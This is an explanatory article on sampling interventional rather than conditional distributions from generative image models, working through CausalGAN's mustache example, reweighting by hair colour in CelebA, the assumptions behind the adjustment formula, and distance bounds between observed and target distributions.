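# Interventional targets for sensitive attributes in generative image models

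## Selecting images by a label and intervening on the label

A generative image model produces new pictures resembling the ones in its training data. The training pictures are a sample from a probability distribution over all possible pictures, in which some kinds are common and others rare. Training adjusts the model so that its output follows that distribution as closely as possible. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one neural network (the generator) turns random numbers into pictures, while a second (the discriminator) is trained to distinguish those pictures from real ones. Training the two against each other improves both. Diffusion models and flow matching, the basis of most newer systems, gradually turn random noise into a picture.

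Users usually want some control over the output, so a conditional model takes a requested label, such as "smiling", along with the random numbers. It learns P(Y | A=a), the distribution of pictures Y among those whose label A has the requested value a. A model that has learned this distribution well reproduces everything typical of those pictures, including traits that nobody requested. In an example from *DoubleGen* (2025), a model trained only on smiling faces over-represents other traits associated with smiling in the data, so its output differs from how the population would look if everyone smiled.

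### CelebA and its labels

Many experiments on this problem use photographs of celebrities. *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced the CelebA dataset for training programs that recognise facial attributes. The dataset holds 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people. "A professional labeling company" gave each photograph forty yes-or-no labels, more than eight million in all. The labels listed in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue include Male, Young, Smiling, Mustache and Blond_Hair. There is no label for race; the closest is Pale_Skin.

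These labels are judgements about photographs, and some are less reliable than others. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 images. They disagreed about Male on 23 images, Mustache on 22 and Blond Hair on 101. The researchers also audited samples of the original labels. About 4% of the images marked male were wrong, against 0.2% of those marked not male. For Mustache, the error rates were 9.6% where the label was true and 7.1% where it was false. Park and He (2026) point out in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* that even when annotators agree, the Male label records how somebody classified a face by its appearance, not the person's biological sex or gender identity. "Sex" in the CelebA experiments therefore means perceived sex.

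### Observing a value and setting it

The distinction between selecting images by a label and intervening on the label comes from the theory of causal models. A causal graph is a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. Its ancestors are all the variables that lead to it through a chain of arrows, and its descendants are those it can influence.

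The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. The deficiency makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to get a migraine, but bananas have no effect on her migraines. On days when she has the deficiency, the probability that she eats a banana and the probability that she gets a migraine are each 0.9. On other days, each is 0.1.

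Suppose someone picks out the days in Cheryl's diary on which she ate a banana. About 65% of them are migraine days, compared with 12% of the other days. She eats a banana on 26% of all days, and on 18% of all days she both eats a banana and has a potassium deficiency, so she is deficient on 69% of the banana days. Potassium deficiency is a confounder here, meaning that it influences both banana eating and migraines and so makes them occur together, although neither affects the other.

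Now suppose Cheryl decides to eat a banana every morning, whatever her potassium level. She is still deficient on 20% of days, so the probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. It would also be 0.26 if she decided never to eat one. This calculation is a simple case of the adjustment formula, which is the starting point for defining the target.

An intervention sets a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other causal relation unchanged. In a causal graph, this removes the arrows into the variable and keeps the arrows out of it, so the change can affect the variable's descendants but gives no evidence about its ancestors. The aim of a randomised drug trial is similar, since a coin flip, rather than a patient's education or insurance, determines who takes the drug. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(A=a) for setting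 A to a from outside, and P(Y | do(A=a)) for the resulting distribution of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this notation can mislead, because do(A=a) is not an event in the original probability space. Conditioning on A=a keeps the cases where A happened to equal a and discards the rest, but filtering the data this way cannot pick out cases where A was set to a by intervention.

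If age makes both spectacles and grey hair more likely, grey hair will be more common among photographs of faces with spectacles than among all the photographs. Putting spectacles on people regardless of age would not change how common grey hair is.

### Three kinds of distribution

*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) uses Pearl's ladder of causation to sort the possible requests to an image model. Y is the image and A is the attribute. Ordinary conditional GANs learn the associational distribution, P(Y | A=a), which is the distribution of pictures that carry the label in the observed data. The interventional distribution, P(Y | do(A=a)), sets A to a regardless of the traits that usually accompany it. Both describe a whole population of pictures.

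The counterfactual distribution describes how a particular image y′ of a person with attribute value a′ would have looked if the value had been a. In this notation, Dash and colleagues write it as P(Y_{A=a} | A=a′, Y=y′). In their method, an encoder first infers the hidden features specific to the photograph. The program then changes the chosen attribute and updates the attributes that depend on it in the graph. Finally, a generator redraws the face from the original hidden features and the new attributes. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) is a more recent system of this kind, built on a text-to-image diffusion model. Its evaluation on CelebA includes a measure of how much each edited face differs from the original.

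Such unit-level counterfactuals are harder to identify from data than the effects of interventions. Two causal models can agree on every observational and interventional distribution and still disagree about what would have happened to one individual, so even a perfect experiment on the population might not determine the answer. A model that samples from an interventional target distribution has to get the proportions right across many images, but it doesn't have to match any of them to a real person's counterfactual image.

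### Women with mustaches

The idea of sampling images from an interventional distribution goes back to *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017), which trained a GAN on CelebA with a causal graph over nine of the labels. Conditional GANs of the time took their labels as independent inputs, so fixing one label did not change the others. *CausalGAN* was meant to allow both conditioning on a label and intervening on it. In the paper's example, a model generates pictures of birds whose species determines their colour. Conditioning on blue should return blue jays, because those are the blue birds in the data. Intervening to make the birds blue should leave the mix of species unchanged, so some of the results will be blue eagles.

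For faces they drew an arrow from Male to Mustache. Leaving the other labels aside, the joint distribution then factorises as

P(Male, Mustache, Y) = P(Male) × P(Mustache | Male) × P(Y | Male, Mustache).

About 42% of CelebA images carry the label Male. Men with mustaches make up 4% of the dataset, and women with mustaches do not occur in it. Conditioning on Mustache=1 therefore gives a share of men of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.00), or practically 1. The operation do(Mustache=1) instead removes the factor P(Mustache | Male) and sets Mustache to 1, which leaves P(Male) × P(Y | Male, Mustache=1). P(Male) does not change, so the share of men stays at 0.42 and the other 58% of the images should show women with mustaches.

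That is the pattern in the generated images. The row of faces conditioned on a mustache contains only men, while the row generated under the intervention mixes men and women, all with the mustache label switched on. Kocaoglu and colleagues repeated the comparison for other labels and with a second architecture, CausalBEGAN. The shares that their graph and the CelebA labels imply are these:

| Label fixed at 1 | Trait counted | Share under the intervention | Share when conditioning |
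|---|---|---|---|
| Mustache | men | 0.42 | about 1 |
| Bald | men | 0.42 | about 1 |
| Wearing Lipstick | men | 0.42 | about 0 |
| Mouth Slightly Open | smiling | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Narrow Eyes | smiling | 0.48 | 0.59 |

None of these numbers comes from counting generated images. The visual evidence is short rows of samples, and the researchers acknowledge that ten images may be too few to show the difference for the two labels linked to smiling. For mustaches, baldness and lipstick, the difference is clear in a handful of faces. But so few samples can't confirm that the proportion of men was 0.42. One of the researchers' label generators, trained separately from the image model, produced the Male label 38% of the time.

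### A label generator and an image generator

CausalGAN reaches this result in two stages. Kocaoglu and colleagues split the task after a single network trained on labels and images together failed to learn the images.

The first network, called the Causal Controller, produces only labels. Its structure follows the causal graph, with a small network for each label that takes the values of that label's parents and some random noise as inputs. Male is generated first and is an input to the network for Mustache. To intervene on Mustache, one overwrites that network's output with 1 and passes the value on to any descendants. To condition on Mustache, one draws complete sets of labels and discards those without a mustache. The labels must be yes or no, but a neural network's output is continuous. The training method brought 96% of the outputs within 0.05 of 0 or 1.

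The second network, the image generator, produces a face to fit the labels it receives. It trains against the usual discriminator and two networks that estimate labels from images. The "Labeler" is trained on real photographs, and the generator's loss is lower when the Labeler recovers the intended labels from generated images. The "Anti-Labeler" is trained on generated images, and early in training the generator's loss is higher when the Anti-Labeler can easily recover the labels. Without this penalty, the generator could satisfy the Labeler by producing the same few typical faces whenever the labels include spectacles. Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that when all the networks are at their optimum, the generator samples from the true distribution of images given the labels. Combined with a correct label generator, it also samples from the correct interventional distributions.

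The proof assumes that every combination of labels has a positive probability in the data. CelebA violates this assumption in the paper's most memorable example, because no training image is labeled as a woman with a mustache. The generated faces are therefore extrapolations, and the data contain no real examples to check them against. The generator has learned how a mustache changes a picture of a man and what a picture of a woman looks like, and it combines the two. The paper reports that this works as long as training does not go on for very long.

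### What the graph takes for granted

Kocaoglu and colleagues supplied CausalGAN with the arrow from Male to Mustache; the model did not learn it from data. They state that a wrong arrow can leave the conditional distributions right and the interventional ones wrong. In one test, they trained the label generator on a graph with an arrow between every pair of labels, and then on the same graph with every arrow reversed. Both versions matched the distribution of the CelebA labels almost perfectly. But in the reversed graph Mustache comes before Male, so do(Mustache=1) would feed into the network for Male and return men almost exclusively. Since the labels fit both graphs equally well, the reason to prefer the first is the common knowledge that growing a mustache does not change a person's sex.

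The published faces were generated using a sparser graph, which fits the data less well. It has no arrow between Young and Male, so the two are independent in it, although the women in CelebA tend to be younger than the men. As a result, 14% of the label generator's cases were older women, compared with 7% of the dataset.

In *Causal Adversarial Network for Learning Conditional and Interventional Distributions*, Moraffah, Moraffah and colleagues (2020) trained a later system on the same photographs. It learns the graph from the labels, so the user doesn't have to draw one. They say they cannot guarantee that it finds the true graph, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to intervene, given what the reversed arrows did.

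CausalGAN also assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the labels. Kocaoglu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such confounders may exist between gender and mustache, but set them aside. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) includes a test case that shows how large the resulting error can be. It uses coloured pictures of handwritten digits and three yes-or-no variables: a treatment, an outcome and a hidden variable that affects both. When the treatment is set from outside, the probability of the outcome is 0.40 with the treatment off and 0.60 with it on. In the observed data, the frequencies are 0.61 and 0.78. A model whose graph had only an arrow from treatment to outcome would give the observed frequencies as the probabilities under intervention, and more data of the same kind would not correct the error.

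These worries are mild for mustaches, because hardly anyone doubts that the arrow runs from sex to mustache. They become harder when the intervention is on sex itself. In the graph that Kocaoglu and colleagues used, Male has no parents, so do(Male=0) has no arrows to cut and returns the same pictures as selecting the women, including their higher rate of blond hair. In *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations*, Dance, Orbanz and colleagues (2026) instead want pictures of women in which hair colour has the same proportions as in the whole population. They define this distribution with the formula for an intervention, but add that it need not match what a causal intervention on sex would produce. *Sampling Interventional Distributions with Orthogonal MMD Flow* (2026) includes an adapted version of their CelebA test and describes it more plainly as hair-colour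 standardisation within each sex group. It remains unclear what it means to set a person's sex or race from outside, and which other traits should then stay the same.

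## The target distribution and the formula that defines it

Suppose the sensitive attribute A is sex, the other attribute X is hair colour, and Y is the picture. All images that share one combination of A and X, such as the pictures of blond women, form a cell. The interventional target mixes the cells for one sex in proportions taken from the whole population:

P(Y(a)) = Σₓ P(Y | X=x, A=a) × P(X=x)

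In this adjustment formula, Y(a) is the picture that would result if A were set to a, and the sum runs over all hair colours. Drawing a picture of a woman from the target means picking a hair colour with the frequency it has among men and women together, then picking a random picture from the cell of women with that hair colour. The calculation for Cheryl's bananas had the same form, and its weights were the shares of deficient and other days in the whole diary.

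The observed distribution is a mixture of the same cells:

P(Y | A=a) = Σₓ P(Y | X=x, A=a) × P(X=x | A=a)

Drawing a woman from the observed distribution means picking a hair colour according to its frequency among women only, then drawing an image of a woman with that hair colour, as in the target. As Dance and colleagues point out, the two distributions differ only in their weights, which are P(X=x) in the target and P(X=x | A=a) in the observed data. Blond women look the same in both, but they make up a different share of the women. If each hair colour were equally common among men and women, the weights would be equal and so would the distributions. Statisticians call averaging over one common distribution of X, as the target does, standardisation or post-stratification.

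X can also be continuous. In another test by Dance and colleagues, A is a handwritten digit, 1 or 6, and X is its colour on a scale from blue to red, with every colour equally common overall. In the setting with the strongest association, the probability that a digit is a 6 rises from 0.08 at the blue end to 0.92 at the red end, so the observed sixes are mostly red. The formula uses an integral over colours instead of a sum, and the target for A=6 contains sixes of every colour in equal proportion.

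### Brown and blond hair in CelebA

For their test on faces, Dance and colleagues built a training set from CelebA in which sex and hair colour are strongly associated. They kept only images labelled with either blond or brown hair, but not both, and removed any labelled with black or grey hair, a bald head or a hat. From the rest they drew about 20,000 images so that 30% of the people are blond, 10% of the blond people are men, and 60% of the brown-haired people are men. These percentages determine the share of each combination of sex and hair colour. The image counts below come from *Sampling Interventional Distributions with Orthogonal MMD Flow*, which uses the same design.

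| Cell | Calculation | Share | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown-haired women | 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.28 | 5,600 |
| Blond women | 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.27 | 5,400 |
| Brown-haired men | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 | 8,400 |
| Blond men | 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.03 | 600 |

Women make up 0.28 + 0.27 = 0.55 of the training set, so the share of blonds among them is 0.27 / 0.55 = 0.491, or 49.1%. Men make up 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45, and the share of blonds among them is 0.03 / 0.45 = 0.067, or 6.7%. In the training set as a whole, the share is 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30. The two formulas therefore use these weights:

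| Request | Distribution | Weight of the brown-haired cell | Weight of the blond cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | observed | 0.509 | 0.491 |
| Women | target | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Men | observed | 0.933 | 0.067 |
| Men | target | 0.700 | 0.300 |

A model that matched the observed distribution would return about 491 blonds among 1,000 women and 67 among 1,000 men, while one that matched the target would return about 300 in each group. In the held-out images that Dance and colleagues use to test their models, 30% of the women and 30% of the men are blond.

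The "population" in this example is the training set, and the experimenters chose the 30%. *DoubleGen* reports that only 15% of CelebA faces are blond, so a target based on the full dataset would contain fewer blonds. The formula leaves the distribution within each cell unchanged. If the blond women in the training set are younger than the brown-haired women, or wear more makeup, the same will be true in the target.

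### When the formula describes an intervention

Anyone can apply the formula to any two labels, as long as the cells contain images. The result is the distribution under an intervention only if three assumptions hold: consistency, no unmeasured confounding given X, and overlap. They enter when one starts from the hypothetical pictures Y(a) and replaces them with observed ones:

P(Y(a)) = Σₓ P(Y(a) | X=x) × P(X=x)

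= Σₓ P(Y(a) | X=x, A=a) × P(X=x)

= Σₓ P(Y | X=x, A=a) × P(X=x)

The first line holds for any distribution. The second uses the people who already have A=a to represent everyone else with the same X. This requires that such people exist (overlap) and that their pictures under A=a have the same distribution as the others' would (no unmeasured confounding). The third line replaces their hypothetical pictures with their actual ones, which requires consistency.

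Smiling, the example from *DoubleGen*, makes a good test case, because a photographer really can ask people to smile.

Consistency means that people who already have A=a look the same as they would if somebody had set A to a. Suppose most smiles in the data are spontaneous, but the intervention is a photographer telling everyone to smile. If posed smiles look different, pictures of spontaneous smiles do not show what the intervention would produce. Wrong labels cause a similar problem, since a picture of a woman mislabelled as male does not show the result of setting the attribute to male.

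No unmeasured confounding means that, among people with the same X, nothing else influences both A and the picture. In CelebA, 18% of smiling faces are blond, compared with 15% of all faces, and 65% of smiling faces are women, compared with 58% of all faces. Adjusting for hair colour alone would bring the share of blonds down to 15%, but would probably still leave too many women. Adding sex to X solves that problem. An influence that has no label is harder to deal with. If celebrities smile more at film premieres than at airports, the adjusted pictures will contain too many red carpets, and it won't be possible to detect this from CelebA's forty labels.

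Such an omission can reverse a conclusion. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) give a medical example in which each patient's age is a number between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients whose age is above 0.8 and treatment 1 to the rest. For one value of the example's free parameter, patients recover under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if it is below 0.3. In the records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5% of the patients on treatment 1 do. But 40% would recover if everyone received treatment 0, against 30% if everyone received treatment 1, so a researcher whose records omit age would recommend the worse treatment.

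Recording age would remove the confounding in this example, but the formula still wouldn't work. No patient above 0.8 received treatment 1, and no patient below 0.8 received treatment 0, so half the cells the formula needs are empty. This violates overlap, the condition that every value of X occurs with every value of A. Overlap requires the propensity, P(A=a | X=x), which is the share of people with trait x who have attribute value a, to be above zero for every x in the population.

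In CelebA, overlap fails for women if X is the mustache label. Under the formula, 4% of women in the target should have mustaches, which is the rate in the whole dataset. But the dataset contains no women with mustaches, so P(Y | X=1, A=female) is undefined, and CausalGAN therefore had to extrapolate. Overlap holds in the hair-colour example, but the propensity for men is only 0.1 among blonds, and everything about blond men must be learned from 600 images.

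Overlap is the only one of the three assumptions that a user can check by counting images. The other two concern unobserved images, and a more accurate generative model does not make these assumptions more plausible. Chen, Shen and Pan (2026), in *Causality-Encoded Diffusion Models for Interventional Sampling and Edge Inference*, note that a standard diffusion model can reproduce the observed distribution without identifying what an intervention would do, because it does not distinguish between causal graphs that fit the data equally well. Their own model requires the user to supply a causal graph.

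Overlap is enough if the goal is only to produce pictures of women with the population's mix of hair colours. Calling the result an intervention on sex also requires the other two assumptions.

### Hard and soft interventions

Setting A to one value for everybody is a hard intervention. A soft intervention instead draws A at random according to a new rule, which may depend on X. Let π(a | x) be the probability that the rule gives the value a to someone with trait x. *Sampling Interventional Distributions with Orthogonal MMD Flow* covers both kinds with one formula, which for discrete variables is

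P_π(Y) = Σₓ Σₐ P(Y | X=x, A=a) × π(a | x) × P(X=x).

If π assigns everyone the same value a with probability 1, the other terms of the inner sum vanish and the formula reduces to the one for P(Y(a)). If π equals the propensities in the data, the formula returns the training distribution unchanged.

In the hair-colour example, assigning sex by a coin flip, regardless of hair colour, is a soft intervention. It gives π = 0.5 in every case, so brown-haired women and brown-haired men each make up 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of the pictures, and blond women and blond men each make up 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Half the people are women and 30% of each sex is blond, so this one intervention both balances the sexes and removes the association between sex and hair colour.

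Soft interventions also need less overlap, since the data only have to contain the combinations that the new rule uses. For mustaches, the rule could make everyone with a mustache a man and make everyone else a man or a woman with equal probability. The pictures would then show 4% men with mustaches, 48% men without and 48% women without, and the formula would never use the empty cell for women with mustaches.

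When A is continuous, a soft intervention is often more natural than a hard one. *Sampling Interventional Distributions with Orthogonal MMD Flow* includes a test with simple white shapes, where X determines a shape and its size and A determines its position. The soft intervention leaves the distribution of positions unchanged in half of the cases and shifts it by a fixed amount in the other half. Each shape and size stays as common as before, but its typical positions change. A hard intervention would put every shape in the same place.

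### A population has no fixed pairs

The targets for women and for men are two collections of pictures, each with fixed shares of smiles, glasses and every other feature. They don't determine which picture of a man belongs with which picture of a woman. For example, if half the pictures in each target show a smile, it could be that everyone would keep their expression if their sex were different, or that every smiling person would look serious and every serious person would smile. Both possibilities are consistent with the same pair of targets.

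*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives a numerical version. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and let the outcome under a be Y(a) = U. The outcome under another value a′ is either Y(a′) = U or Y(a′) = 1 − U. Both rules give outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no amount of data on the two groups can distinguish them. But if the outcome is a picture's brightness, a picture with brightness 0.9 under a has a counterpart under a′ with brightness 0.9 by the first rule and 0.1 by the second.

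*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) distinguishes interventions, which concern the distribution of outcomes in a single world, from counterfactuals, which concern the joint distribution across several worlds. A unit-level counterfactual, which concerns one particular person, depends on how outcomes are linked across these worlds, and interventional distributions don't specify that link.

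Bodik (2026), in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome*, shows how much a prediction can depend on the link between a person's two possible outcomes, which the method represents as a correlation ρ, given X. Suppose patients with certain characteristics have an average blood pressure of 140 without a drug and 130 with it, with the same spread around both averages. One of these patients did not take the drug and has a blood pressure of 160, which is 20 above average. The patient's predicted blood pressure with the drug is 130 + ρ × 20, which gives 130 if ρ is 0, 140 if it is 0.5, and 150 if it is 1. All three values of ρ fit the same data, because nobody is observed both with and without the drug.

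Bodik calls assumptions about this dependence cross-world assumptions and recommends trying a range of plausible values. One reason to expect a positive correlation is that a patient's general health affects both outcomes. Extra measurements on some patients can narrow the range. The task is much harder for images because blood pressure is one number, whereas each image in the hair-colour test has 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers.

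### What a pair of faces can show

*Counterfactual World Models* proves that giving a generator the same random numbers twice, once with a request for a woman and once with a request for a man, does not determine the pairing either, though the two faces may look like siblings. Suppose the random numbers z come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero. If the generator were changed to use −z whenever the request is for a man, it would produce the same distribution of men, but every woman would have a different partner. Training rewards only the right distributions, so it does not favor either version.

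The same problem affects *Causal-Adapter*, which works backwards from a real photograph to the random numbers behind it and reuses them for the edited face. *Causal-Adapter* tests whether its edits are valid counterfactuals by measuring how well it can recover the original photographs. It does substantially better than an earlier system, but the paper acknowledges that exact identification remains an open problem. Reversibility is also weak evidence that an edit is valid, because two rules can both be perfectly reversible and still give different edits. For example, one rule might turn a brightness of 0.9 into 0.1, and back into 0.9 when applied again, while another leaves the brightness unchanged.

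Where the physics is well understood, an extra assumption can link what happened under one action to what would have happened under another. In the main example of *Counterfactual World Models*, a hidden current pushes a boat off course. If heading and current act as separate forces, the current causes nearly the same drift over a short time whatever the heading, so one can add the observed drift to the prediction for another heading. In four simulated systems, predictions explained 38–46% of the variation in true counterfactual outcomes without this kind of correction and 86–96% with it. The researchers could measure the improvement because a simulator can repeat an event with the same disturbance and a different action. Counterfactual images of celebrities can't be checked this way, because nobody can photograph the same person as they would have looked with a different sex.

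Work on interventional targets produces a different kind of before-and-after pair. Dance and colleagues gradually change observed pictures of women until the whole collection matches the target for women. Some blond women become brown-haired, and much of the face stays the same. Both pictures in a pair show a woman, so the pair is not meant to show what she would look like as a man. Nor does it show that her hair would have been brown under some intervention. Among 1,000 women, 491 of them blond, 191 blonds have to change if no brown-haired woman turns blond, but the target does not determine which 191. The choice depends on the method, one version of which favours small changes to the picture. Dance and colleagues state that the results are not unit-level counterfactuals. *Sampling Interventional Distributions with Orthogonal MMD Flow* gives the same warning about its own sequences of gradually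 changing faces.

The same limit applies to anyone who audits another system with such images. Suppose a face-recognition program fails on 10% of the pictures in the target for women and 10% of those in the target for men. The auditor can conclude that the average failure rate is the same once hair colour has the same distribution in both groups. But even if the targets did describe an intervention on sex, the program's success could depend on sex for anywhere from 0% of people, if it fails on the same people either way, to 20%, if it fails on entirely different people.

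## How the observed distribution differs from the target

The observed distribution of women and the target for women contain the same two kinds of picture in different proportions. Subtracting one formula from the other leaves a product:

P(Y | A=a) − P(Y(a)) = [P(blond | A=a) − P(blond)] × [P(Y | blond, A=a) − P(Y | brown, A=a)]

The left bracket compares the weights. It is 0.491 − 0.300 = 0.191 for women and 0.067 − 0.300 = −0.233 for men. The right bracket compares blond and brown-haired people of the same sex. If either bracket is zero, the observed distribution equals the target.

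### A limit on the gap

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. An event can be any set of pictures, such as all those with blond hair or all those with a smile. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no pictures in common. Dance and colleagues use it to limit the gap for any number of trait values:

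TV(P(Y(a)), P(Y | A=a)) ≤ D × TV(P(X), P(X | A=a))

Here D is the largest TV between any two cells with the same a. To see why the bound holds, we can turn the observed weights into the target weights by moving weight from the over-represented trait values to the under-represented ones. The total moved is the TV between P(X | A=a) and P(X). Moving a small weight replaces that share of pictures with pictures from another cell, which changes the probability of any event by at most D times the weight. Dance and colleagues call this the Dobrushin inequality, but *Obtaining Measure Concentration from Markov Contraction* (2007) traces it back to Markov.

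With two hair colours, the bound is an equality because all the weight moves between the same two cells. Few pictures could pass as both blond and brown-haired, so D is close to 1 and the gap is close to its maximum of 0.191 for women and 0.233 for men. The gap is probably a little smaller than these values, since people often disagree about who is blond. If a tenth of the pictures in each cell would fit equally well in the other, D would be 0.9 and the gap for women would be 0.172.

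For a trait that barely shows, the difference in weights is much larger than the gap. If X were contact lenses instead of hair colour, with the same weights but a D of only 0.05, the gap for women would be 0.191 × 0.05, or about 0.01.

The full bound can also be loose when X has more than two values, because D depends on the most dissimilar cells even if no weight moves between them. Suppose that in the observed data the share of women with dark brown hair is 0.2 too high, the share with light brown hair is 0.2 too low, and the share with blond hair is correct. If the TV between the two shades of brown is 0.1 and the TV between blond and either shade is 1, the bound is 0.2 while the true gap is 0.02.

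A gap of 0.191 is hard to detect from a single picture. Suppose someone sees one picture of a woman, equally likely to come from either distribution, and has to guess which. The best strategy is to guess "observed" if she is blond and "target" if she is not, which is right about 60% of the time (0.5 × 0.491 + 0.5 × 0.700). With a thousand pictures from the same distribution, the answer would be obvious.

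The gap also limits the error in an audit that uses observed pictures in place of the target. If a face-recognition program fails on 4% of brown-haired women and 14% of blond women, its failure rate is 8.9% on the observed distribution and 7.0% on the target. The difference is the gap, 0.191, times the 10 percentage points between the two groups' failure rates. It can be at most 19.1 percentage points, as when a program fails on every blond woman and no others.

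### How far the pictures have to move

Total variation (TV) does not depend on how different two pictures look. If every picture became very slightly darker, the TV could be as large as if every face had turned into a car. The Wasserstein-2 distance (W2) does depend on the size of the change. It is the square root of the smallest average squared change that can turn one collection of pictures into the other.

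Dance and colleagues prove a bound on this distance too. It requires pictures to vary smoothly with the trait: if X changes by some amount, the W2 between the corresponding cells must be at most L times that amount. Then

W2(P(Y(a)), P(Y | A=a)) ≤ L × W2(P(X), P(X | A=a)).

The proof starts with the optimal transport plan from the observed distribution of trait values to the population's. Whenever this plan moves mass from x to x′, a picture from cell x can be turned into one from cell x′ at a transport cost bounded by L. Together these changes turn the observed distribution of pictures into the target, so the minimum transport cost between the two is at most the total cost of these changes.

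For hair colour, the plan changes 191 of every 1,000 women from blond to brown and leaves the other 809 unchanged. If R is the W2 distance between the women's blond and brown-haired cells, the root-mean-square change is at most √0.191 × R, or 0.44R. For men, with R measured between the men's cells, it is at most √0.233 × R, or 0.48R.

The test with coloured digits shows how the bound works for a continuous trait. The probability that a digit is a 6 follows a logistic rule, where x is the colour from 0 (blue) to 1 (red) and w is the slope:

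P(A=6 | X=x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w(x − 1/2)))

A larger slope w makes colour a better predictor of the digit. The W2 distance between the sixes' colours and the population's is about 0.05 at w=1, 0.18 at w=5 and 0.25 at w=10. At w=5, the observed sixes therefore need a colour shift of at most 0.18, on the scale from blue to red, to match the target.

### What the two distributions have in common

Reweighting changes how common a picture is but, as long as overlap holds, it cannot make an impossible picture possible. By Bayes' rule, moving from the observed distribution to the target multiplies the weight of a cell by

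P(X=x) / P(X=x | A=a) = P(A=a) / P(A=a | X=x).

This factor is 0.45 / 0.1 = 4.5 for blond men and 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75 for brown-haired men. If every propensity is at least some fixed ε > 0, the factor lies between P(A=a) and P(A=a)/ε. The two distributions therefore have the same support, roughly the set of pictures that can occur. Every kind of man in the target also occurs among the observed men, though perhaps rarely.

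The same limits on the factor mean that the two distributions have similar tails, where the extreme values lie. Dance and colleagues prove that any non-negative quantity has a finite average under the target exactly when it has one under the observed distribution. This matters for outcomes such as incomes or medical costs, but hardly for pictures, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

Even when every propensity is positive, propensities arbitrarily close to zero can make the observed average very different from the target average. Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a person with X = x gets a treatment with probability x, and treating that person costs 1/x. Few people with a small x get the treatment, so the average cost among treated people is 2. If everyone got it, the average would be infinite.

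Features that are unrelated to X within group a also keep their distribution. If half of the blond women and half of the brown-haired women smile, then half of all women smile, however the two hair colours are weighted. In the digit test, the shape of a 6 doesn't depend on its colour, so the sixes have the same mix of shapes in the observed data and in the target.

The condition is stricter than it may sound. Hair colour doesn't make anyone smile, but if 55% of blond women and 45% of brown-haired women smiled, 49.9% of women would be smiling in the observed distribution and 48.0% in the target. If the blond women in the data are younger than the brown-haired women, correcting the share of blonds will also raise the women's average age.

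Dance and colleagues also prove that, under a further technical condition, there is a transformation that turns the observed distribution into the target without changing any picture's unaffected features. In the digit test, this would mean recolouring each 6 without changing its shape. However, a trained model might find a different transformation that gives the right distribution but alters the shapes.

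### A label with no effect

The observed groups can differ even if the label has no effect. Suppose an archivist stores photographs on two disks and puts 90% of the blond people and 40% of the brown-haired people on the first disk. If 30% of the people are blond, the first disk is 49.1% blond and the second is 6.7% blond, the same shares as for women and men in the CelebA test. Moving a photograph to another disk doesn't change anyone's hair color, so the target distribution for each disk is that of the whole archive, which is 30% blond.

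Dance and colleagues include an example of this kind in which each outcome is a point on a plane instead of a picture. X is a random point from a two-dimensional bell curve, and Y is X plus random noise. A=1 is more likely the further X lies in one diagonal direction. A does not enter the equation for Y, so P(Y(0)) = P(Y(1)) = P(Y).

*Sampling Interventional Distributions with Orthogonal MMD Flow* uses the same example with a logistic slope of 3. At that slope, the average outcomes for A=1 and A=0 lie on opposite sides of the centre in the diagonal direction, each about 0.7 standard deviations of X away. Someone who mistook the observed groups for the targets would conclude that A moves the outcome by about 1.4 standard deviations, when its true effect is zero. A correct method has to give both groups the same distribution.

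### The cost of weak overlap

The most direct way to correct the proportions is to weight some pictures more heavily than others. Inverse-propensity weighting gives each picture with A=a the weight 1/P(A=a | X=x). In the CelebA test, a picture of a blond man gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and a picture of a brown-haired man gets 1/0.6 = 1.67. The 600 blond men then count as 6,000 and the 8,400 brown-haired men as 14,000, so 30% of the weighted men are blond, which matches the target.

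However, counting a picture ten times doesn't provide ten pictures' worth of information. If 60 of the 600 blond men happen to be wearing sunglasses, they count as 600 men with sunglasses, and a chance excess among them counts ten times as well. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) describes as the number of units that effectively contribute. The formula, which the paper credits to Kish (1965), is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

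men: 20,000² / (8,400 × 1.67² + 600 × 10²) ≈ 4,800

women: 20,000² / (5,600 × 2.5² + 5,400 × 1.11²) ≈ 9,600

The 9,000 images of men carry about as much information as 4,800 images drawn directly from the target, and the 11,000 images of women carry about as much as 9,600. Only one man in fifteen is blond, but blond men account for 72% of the sampling variance in the men's average for a feature that varies equally among blond and non-blond men.

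These numbers are rules of thumb. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting survey data, notes that Kish's formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. But in the CelebA test, the weights depend on hair colour, which is visible in the picture. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) points out that the same weighted sample can estimate one quantity well and another very badly.

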